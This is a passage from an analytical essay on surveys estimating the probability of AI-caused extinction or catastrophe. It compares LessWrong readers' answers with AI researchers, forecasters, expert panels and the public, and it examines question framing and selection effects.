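The median was also 5% when the question added "within the next 100 years", but 10% when it was about extinction caused by humans losing control of AI. These answers don't fit together well, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction that way can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The researchers may have been choosing between round numbers, so the difference between 5% and 10% should not carry much weight.

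AI Impacts' question also covers more than LessWrong's did, because it includes permanent disempowerment that leaves most people alive and has no deadline. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the risk respondents attributed to literal extinction, but suspects the share is low. Even so, the researchers' mean in 2023 was about as high as the highest average consistent with LessWrong's 2014 answers.

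Alexander's post also covers a survey of people working in AI safety and governance, who gave somewhat higher figures. Their median was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a much higher figure, a mean of 50.5%, among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' basic question before the event began.

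On LessWrong, people with closer ties to the site were more worried, but evidence for a similar pattern elsewhere is mixed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Its questions measured agreement with statements, not probability estimates. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, however, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability as everyone else, 5%.

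AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark. For that paper, researchers asked 241 language models from 33 developers the basic question. The models learned from human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their 10% is not an independent estimate.

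### Were LessWrong readers unusually pessimistic?

LessWrong readers thought a catastrophe of some kind was more likely than the tournament's participants did, but probably no more likely than the conference's participants did. The median reader gave a 20% chance that over 90% of people would die before 2100. At the Oxford conference, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from all causes was 19%. Alexander's question didn't require everyone to die, so the conference's participants would presumably have given it a higher figure.

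The tournament's experts also had a median of 20%, but for the death of only a tenth of humanity, and they gave extinction a 6% chance. Their figure for 90% dead should therefore lie between 6% and 20%, and the superforecasters' between 1% and 9%. The tournament covered fewer years, but this explains little of the difference, because at a constant yearly risk the LessWrong median in 2011 would still have been about 18% for 2022 to 2100.

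Members of the public could be even more pessimistic. In 2013, Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and 24% of them put the chance of human extinction within a century at 50% or more. Fewer than a quarter of LessWrong respondents that year put the chance of any catastrophe that high, even counting catastrophes that would leave hundreds of millions of people alive.

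The answer options in Randle and Eckersley's survey may have encouraged high answers. They attached words to the odds, so that 2 in 10 was a "slight possibility" and the lowest answer, 1 in 100, meant no chance or almost none. Someone who chose by the words could have given a much higher number than they intended. When 395 Americans typed their own percentages in a 2018 online survey, the median estimate for extinction within a century was 5%, and only 13% of respondents put the chance at 50% or more.

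An experiment alongside the tournament found a far larger effect. The organisers gave some members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them for odds in the form "1 in X" instead of a percentage. Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results, because a researcher who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also notes that only one study has found the effect.

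Alexander asked LessWrong readers for percentages too, so some of them might have given much lower estimates if asked for odds. LessWrong readers had more practice with tiny probabilities than most people, but nobody tested how the format affected their answers.

### How much of the risk do experts now attribute to AI?

In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely a catastrophe was from AI and how likely one was from any cause, which Alexander never did. The experts belong to a panel that forecasts the effects of AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as having 339 members from industry, academia and elsewhere.

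The survey ran from 19 May to 10 June and again defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, they put the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, they put that chance at 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%.

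The organisers also divided each expert's figure for AI by that expert's total. The median share was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress, so at least half of the experts attributed two thirds or more of the risk to AI in the rapid scenario. Assuming that at most one disaster happens, and apart from exact ties, only the 17.6% of LessWrong readers who named AI in 2014 could have attributed half or more of their total to it. Experts who expect rapid progress to 2030 would therefore rank AI first much more often than LessWrong's readers did.

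Some of the difference may come from what people count as an AI catastrophe. Panel members who gave AI a large share argued that AI was becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Alexander's form listed AI and an engineered pandemic as separate answers, and respondents could choose only one.

In the same survey, estimates for AI alone depended strongly on how severe the event had to be. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the figures were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress.

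"Catastrophic" AI risk can therefore refer to very different levels of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business continued as usual. Their examples were a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Alexander's threshold would require more than seven billion deaths today.

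### Which figures can be compared?

The letters in the last column show which rows can reasonably be compared. Rows qualify if they have roughly the same deadline and conditions, and if their events are the same or one includes the other. Where a row gives two tournament figures, the experts' comes first.

| | Who answered | Event | Deadline | Condition | Statistic | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
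| A | LessWrong, 2014 | Over 90% die, any cause | 2100 | None | Median 20% | B, C, D |
| B | Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | None | Median 19% | A, C, D |
| C | Tournament, 2022 | Extinction, any cause | 2100 | None | Medians 6% and 1% | A, B |
| D | Public in four countries, 2013 | Extinction, any cause | 100 years | None | 24% answered 50% or more | A, B |
| E | Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction, AI | 2100 | None | Median 5% | F |
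| F | Tournament, 2022 | Extinction, AI | 2100 | None | Medians 3% and 0.38% | E |
| G | Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction, engineered pandemic | 2100 | None | Median 2% | H |
| H | Tournament, 2022 | Extinction, engineered pathogen | 2100 | None | Medians 1% and 0.01% | G |
| I | Tournament, 2022 | Over 10% die, AI | 2100 | None | Medians 12% and 2.13% | J, loosely |
| J | Expert panel, 2026 | Over 10% die, AI | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | Medians 2% and 10% | I, loosely |
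| K | Technical AI researchers, 2012–2013 | Existential catastrophe, AI | None | Human-level AI exists | About 7% | L |
| L | Respondents in speculative fields, 2012–2013 | Existential catastrophe, AI | None | Human-level AI exists | About 20% | K |
| M | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar, AI | None | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | N |
| N | Harvard audience | Extinction or similar, AI | None | None | Mean 50.5% | M |

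Row D gives a share of people, so it needs the spread of answers in the other surveys, not just their medians.

LessWrong's figure for unfriendly AI is a share of respondents, not a probability, so it isn't in the table. The 2014 share, 16.2%, equals the mean answer of AI researchers in 2023 only by coincidence.

### Do accurate forecasters worry less?

The tournament's results so far give little reason to prefer either the experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe or the superforecasters' 2.13%. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on any of the long-term risks. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall.

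The experts did better than the superforecasters on questions about AI. Four questions were about how well AI would do on tests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, where it reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that result an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across all four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

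This should make people more sceptical of the superforecasters' low figures, since one of their main arguments against AI risk was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time. But the four questions all concern the same wave of progress, so they are closer to one test than to four. A forecaster could also underestimate how fast AI will advance and still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity.

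Another possible test, how well participants predicted other people's forecasts, favours the superforecasters. Participants who did best on it gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the AI experts, the best fifth (only five people) had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe, compared with 12% for the whole group. But superforecasters did well on this test mainly because they were good at predicting each other, which may just mean that they know each other's opinions.

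Four months of discussion did little to bring the two sides' views closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-term forecasts but not extreme short-term ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

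LessWrong's trivia questions were a poor test of its readers' judgement of catastrophe, and so far the tournament's real forecasts have not been a much better test of such judgement. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

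## How far do selection effects limit what the results show?

Selection could distort the LessWrong results at three points. People had to find the site and keep reading it, then notice the survey and fill it in, and then answer the question about the most likely disaster. At each point, the people who dropped out may have viewed AI differently from those who remained.

Which selection effects matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. For learning what LessWrong readers thought, it matters which readers took the survey, but not how they became readers. For using their opinions as evidence about the danger of unfriendly AI, it also matters why they were reading LessWrong.

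### How people came to the site

Each year, 40% to 46% of respondents had either been reading since the Overcoming Bias days or arrived through Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. These figures come from *2011 Survey Results*, *2012 Survey Results*, Alexander's write-up for 2013 and *2014 Survey Results*.

| How respondents found LessWrong | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
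|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading since Overcoming Bias | 27.7% | 22.2% | 17.4% | 14.0% |
| Yudkowsky's fan fiction | 18.0% | 21.9% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Link from a blog or other site | 23.8% | 23.5% | 22.8% | 30.9% |
| Friend | 11.1% | 12.3% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Search engine | 8.8% | not stated | 9.0% | 7.6% |

Readers who came from Overcoming Bias had probably read Yudkowsky and Hanson's arguments about the Singularity before LessWrong existed. Those who came from the fan fiction had read a story about rational thinking, and some knew little else about its author. The Overcoming Bias group was about one and a half times as large as the fan fiction group in 2011, but barely half as large by 2014.

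If readers who found LessWrong through Overcoming Bias had been much more likely to name AI, AI's share of the vote should have fallen as they became a smaller share of respondents. It fell in 2012 but was back to 16.2% by 2014, almost the same as in 2011. How people found the site therefore doesn't seem to have had a large effect on their answers, although other changes could have hidden such an effect.

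The blogs and sites that sent the most readers were mostly about subjects other than AI. In 2011, the top two were Common Sense Atheism, named by 18 people, and Hacker News, a forum for programmers, named by 11. By 2014, Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, had overtaken both. These sites would have brought in many sceptics and programmers, but not necessarily people who already feared AI.

Many people also stopped taking part. In *Number of Members on LessWrong*, a 2012 discussion, a reader named Vladimir Nesov reported that about 4,400 accounts had posted comments since August 2009, but only about 1,600 had done so since March 2012. Nearly two thirds of the accounts had not commented for months. Some of their owners were presumably still reading, but with turnover this large, many sceptics could have dropped out.

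### Who took the survey?

Nesov also found that 1,390 accounts had posted at least ten comments. Only 622 respondents to the 2012 survey had ever commented, so at least 768 of those accounts belonged to people who did not take it. Alexander concluded that these people had either left the site or missed the survey.

Alexander knew several people with close ties to the community who had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it to them in person. One friend spent more time in the site's chat channel than on the site, and another mostly just went to meetups. He also knew people who had arguably built their lives around the community but had never taken the survey. One reader commented that Alexander had said the form would stay open for "about a month", so they kept putting it off until it closed.

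Casual readers were probably even less likely to respond. Another reader in the 2012 discussion cited a counter that showed about 12,000 visits a day and guessed that LessWrong had around 3,000 lurkers. If so, the 545 lurkers who took the survey were 18% of them, while the 622 respondents who had commented equal 39% of the 1,600 accounts active since March. Both percentages are rough because some people had several accounts or visited from several devices.

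People with closer ties to the site named AI more often, so including more lurkers would probably have lowered AI's share. Including the people who only used the chat channel or went to meetups might have raised it.

The missing commenters alone could have changed AI's share substantially. If the 768 missing accounts all belonged to separate people who still read the site, the 2012 share could have been anywhere from 8.2%, if none of them would have named AI, to 47.3%, if all of them would have. Among respondents it was 13.4%. The order of the two leading risks is harder to change. For AI to overtake the engineered pandemic, the missing people would have had to favor AI over the pandemic by about 15 percentage points in their answers, whereas respondents named the pandemic more often by nine.

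There is also little reason to think that people avoided the survey because of their views on AI. It was a long questionnaire about the whole community, and someone who thought AI risk was nonsense could still have wanted to report their politics or diet. Any bias was more likely to come from how often people visited the site and how much they cared about it. Publicity mattered in a later survey. According to *2023 Survey Results* (2024), responses rose and fell as the organiser advertised the form in one place after another.

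The 2012 data could give some idea of what the missing people thought. Alexander estimated that 500 of his respondents had taken the 2011 survey and 400 had been around at the time but had not taken it, so about 44% of those who could have taken it missed it. An analyst should be able to identify most of those who missed it in the public file and compare their answers with those of people who took both surveys. If the two groups named AI equally often, missing a survey was probably unrelated to opinions about AI. The comparison would still leave out anyone who never took a survey.

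### Who skipped the question?

Respondents were more likely to skip questions that came late in the survey or were difficult. In 2012, only 0.5% left the question about their sex blank, but about 20% skipped some of the later questions, including a well-known puzzle in decision theory. In the section on probabilities, 1,098 people estimated the chance that God exists, but only 1,005 estimated the chance that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

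People who skipped the question could have distorted AI's share less than readers who didn't take the survey could. If the 117 people who named none of the listed disasters in 2014 had each chosen one, AI's share would have been between 16.2% and 24.0%.

Unanswered questions are a greater problem for anyone who wants to compare groups of respondents. One reader of the 2012 results expected conscientious people to skip fewer questions, but found no correlation between skipped questions and conscientiousness scores from a personality test. Another reader pointed out that only people willing to complete a long, separate test had a score, so the comparison left out many of those most likely to skip questions. Only 453 of the 1,195 respondents gave a conscientiousness score.

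The analysis that linked closer ties to LessWrong with fear of AI may have a similar weakness. It used karma as one of its three measures of commitment, but 406 of the 1,090 respondents in 2011 left that question blank. Alexander assumed many of them had no karma or no account. If he was right, karma data were missing mainly for casual readers, whom the analysis compared with committed members.

### How the mix of readers changes the result

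An invented example shows how much AI's share could depend on who responds. Suppose that 24% of committed readers name AI and 18% name an engineered pandemic, while among casual readers 10% name AI and 24% name the pandemic. If *c* is the proportion of committed readers in the group, AI's share is:

24% × *c* + 10% × (1 − *c*)

| Committed readers | Casual readers | Name AI | Name an engineered pandemic |
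|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 11.4% | 23.4% |
| 25% | 75% | 13.5% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| 75% | 25% | 20.5% | 19.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 22.6% | 18.6% |

AI's share doubles from the top row to the bottom row, even though nobody in this example changes their mind. AI overtakes the pandemic once committed readers make up more than 70% of the group.

The middle row resembles the 2014 survey in its mix of readers and in its votes. If the site had 1,600 active commenters and 3,000 lurkers, and commenters count as committed, about 35% of readers were committed. With the invented rates, AI's share among all readers would be 14.9%, two points lower than in the middle row, and the pandemic's lead would grow from four points to seven.

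An analyst could replace the invented rates with real ones, because Alexander asked people both how they used the site and which disaster they thought most likely. The proportion of committed readers would still be a guess, since nobody had a list of everyone who read LessWrong. Reweighting also corrects only the balance between the two groups, and assumes that lurkers who took the survey thought like lurkers who didn't, and likewise for commenters.

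### Are steady results a good sign?

Most answers had barely changed since 2009, and in 2011 Alexander took this as support for treating the results as "a direct line to prevailing rationalist opinion" and not as the views of one random group.

The similarity between the 2009 and 2011 results makes a fluke less likely. The 2009 survey had only 166 respondents, so at most 15% of those in 2011 could have taken both, and two mostly separate groups would rarely give similar answers by chance. But Alexander recruited both groups through posts on LessWrong. If lurkers were half as likely as commenters to respond in each year, both results would be skewed toward commenters' views and would still agree. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same imbalance.

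His comparison also says nothing about the ranking of disasters, which had no published count for 2009 and shifted noticeably in 2012.

Repeat respondents became more of a problem in the later surveys. If the 500 people in the 2012 survey who had also taken the 2011 one had named AI at 2011's average rate of 16.5%, and all kept their answers, they would account for about 82 of AI's 160 votes in 2012. Only 11% of the other 695 respondents would then have named it. The published share fell by three points from 2011, but the repeat respondents and everyone else would differ by more than five. By 2014, 757 of the 1,355 people who answered the question about earlier surveys had taken one.

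The 2016 survey is a somewhat better check because its organisers also sought out the LessWrong diaspora. AI's share of the votes for listed disasters was the same as in 2014, which makes it less likely that the share depended on how Alexander recruited respondents. The 2016 survey can't show what people outside the wider community thought.

### Do people join because they are afraid?

Even if every LessWrong reader had taken every survey, the results would only show what readers believed. *Community bias in threat evaluation*, a LessWrong post from January 2014, argues that communities overrate the threats in their own subject, an argument readers had tested on LessWrong's programmers. Its author expected environmentalists to name global warming or pollution as the greatest threat, readers of a left-wing blog to name inequality, Catholic bishops to name abortion or sexual immorality, and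 many people on LessWrong to name unfriendly AI. One of these groups might be right, but the author would treat all their claims with caution.

Readers disagreed about why this happens. One argued that people become environmentalists because they fear global warming, not the other way round. Another thought people more often join for social reasons and then notice the information that makes them afraid, but offered only a couple of acquaintances as evidence. The same reader knew of no social pressure to join LessWrong, but thought members who wanted to fit in would feel pressure to agree about AI.

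The number of LessWrong members who worry about unfriendly AI is poor evidence that it is dangerous if the fear drew them to the site or if they adopted it to fit in. The number would be better evidence if good arguments had changed their minds after they joined, but we can't tell from the surveys how often that happened.

Another reader tried to refute the post with an astronomy forum's poll on the greatest danger of the 21st century. Nuclear war came first with 19.8% and asteroids received only 8.4%, so a community does not always rank its own subject first. But 8.4% is about twice the highest share asteroids received on LessWrong (4.3%), and AI's 4.5% on the astronomy forum was roughly a third of its share on LessWrong. Each group therefore gave its own subject more weight than the other group did, as one would expect if the post were right.

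The two polls had different wording and different lists of answers, so the exact ratios mean little. For example, biological weapons received 3.5% of the vote on the astronomy forum, while engineered pandemics led on LessWrong with about a fifth. LessWrong had no special focus on biology that could explain such a large gap.

### How many independent opinions?

Because many readers had learned about AI from the same few writers, their mistakes would not have cancelled out as independent ones do. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*, then *n* opinions are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

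*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between respondents is only 0.1, 1,500 of them are equivalent to about ten independent opinions. Doubling the number of respondents would hardly change this, because ten is the limit at that correlation. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI risk, but the calculation shows that a small shared bias can cancel most of the benefit of a large survey.

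### Are AI researchers selected for optimism?

Surveying people who build AI instead may not avoid selection effects. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to spend a career creating it. The field may therefore attract people who expect AI to go well, just as LessWrong attracted people who feared it wouldn't.

*No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, a post on the EA Forum, offers some indirect support for this. It responds to a journalist's suggestion that computer science students had convinced each other that their own subject could save the world. The post argues that the first people to worry about AI were more often mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers, and that many computer scientists came round later. Its author was studying genetics and economics at the time. Computer scientists may have been slow to worry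 because they were optimists, or because they had not heard the argument. Many later changed their minds, which suggests that any optimism they started with was not fixed.

Surveys of AI researchers also depend on who agrees to answer. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017), Katja Grace of AI Impacts published the views of 355 machine learning researchers on how good or bad the results of advanced AI would be. Nearly four times as many researchers had not answered, and she acknowledged that she did not know what they thought.

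Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Some required respondents to assume that people would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. If others refused for the same reason, the survey would have lost some of the people least worried about extinction.

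Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took the survey but later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, did not reply to her invitation because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that those who did reply were more junior or especially keen to be heard.

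### How AI Impacts answers its critics

AI Impacts says that 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 took the survey. To keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part, it described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction first came up on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

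Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, which is good evidence that enthusiasts did not create the result. This doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, though, because even without the especially worried respondents, the sample still lacks the people who refused because they thought the questions alarmist.

AI Impacts suspects that few people declined to respond because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents did, but AI Impacts thinks even that is unlikely. AI Impacts' figures imply that no more than 45% of respondents put the risk below 5%. Even if 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions and all of them would have answered below 5%, the median would still be 5%, though only just. At most 49.7% of everyone contacted would have answered below 5%, assuming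 the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents.

If the 85% who did not answer were less worried for any other reason, the result would be much less secure. A little more than half of them would have to put the risk below 5% to bring the median for the whole group below 5%. AI Impacts found differences in who responded, but these would not all bias the result in the same direction. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part and generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk.

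AI Impacts accepts that some bias remains and suggests paying some researchers much more than the usual $50 to see whether the answers change. Alexander could not have run a similar test on LessWrong because he had no list of readers to invite.

### What can a low vote for AI show?

Only about one in six readers named AI, and neither Yudkowsky's influence nor the kind of people who joined his site explains why the share was so low. The low share is therefore better evidence of readers' opinions than a very high one, which would have looked like groupthink, as a reader joked in 2011. If selection mostly raised AI's share, the result also suggests that people less exposed to Yudkowsky's arguments were even less likely to put AI first in those years. The astronomy poll is consistent with this.

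The fact that even these readers did not put AI first is little evidence about how dangerous it is. It would be evidence of safety only if readers were more likely to vote this way if AI was safe than if it wasn't. In 2012 they had no advanced AI to observe. They would have read the same essays and seen the same news whether or not AI would eventually prove dangerous, so they would probably have voted in much the same way.

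Their votes could still be informative if careful readers tend to recognise a good argument. But each person was comparing AI with seven other disasters. If readers had learned in 2012 that engineered viruses were twice as dangerous as they had thought, AI would have lost votes without anyone becoming less afraid of it.
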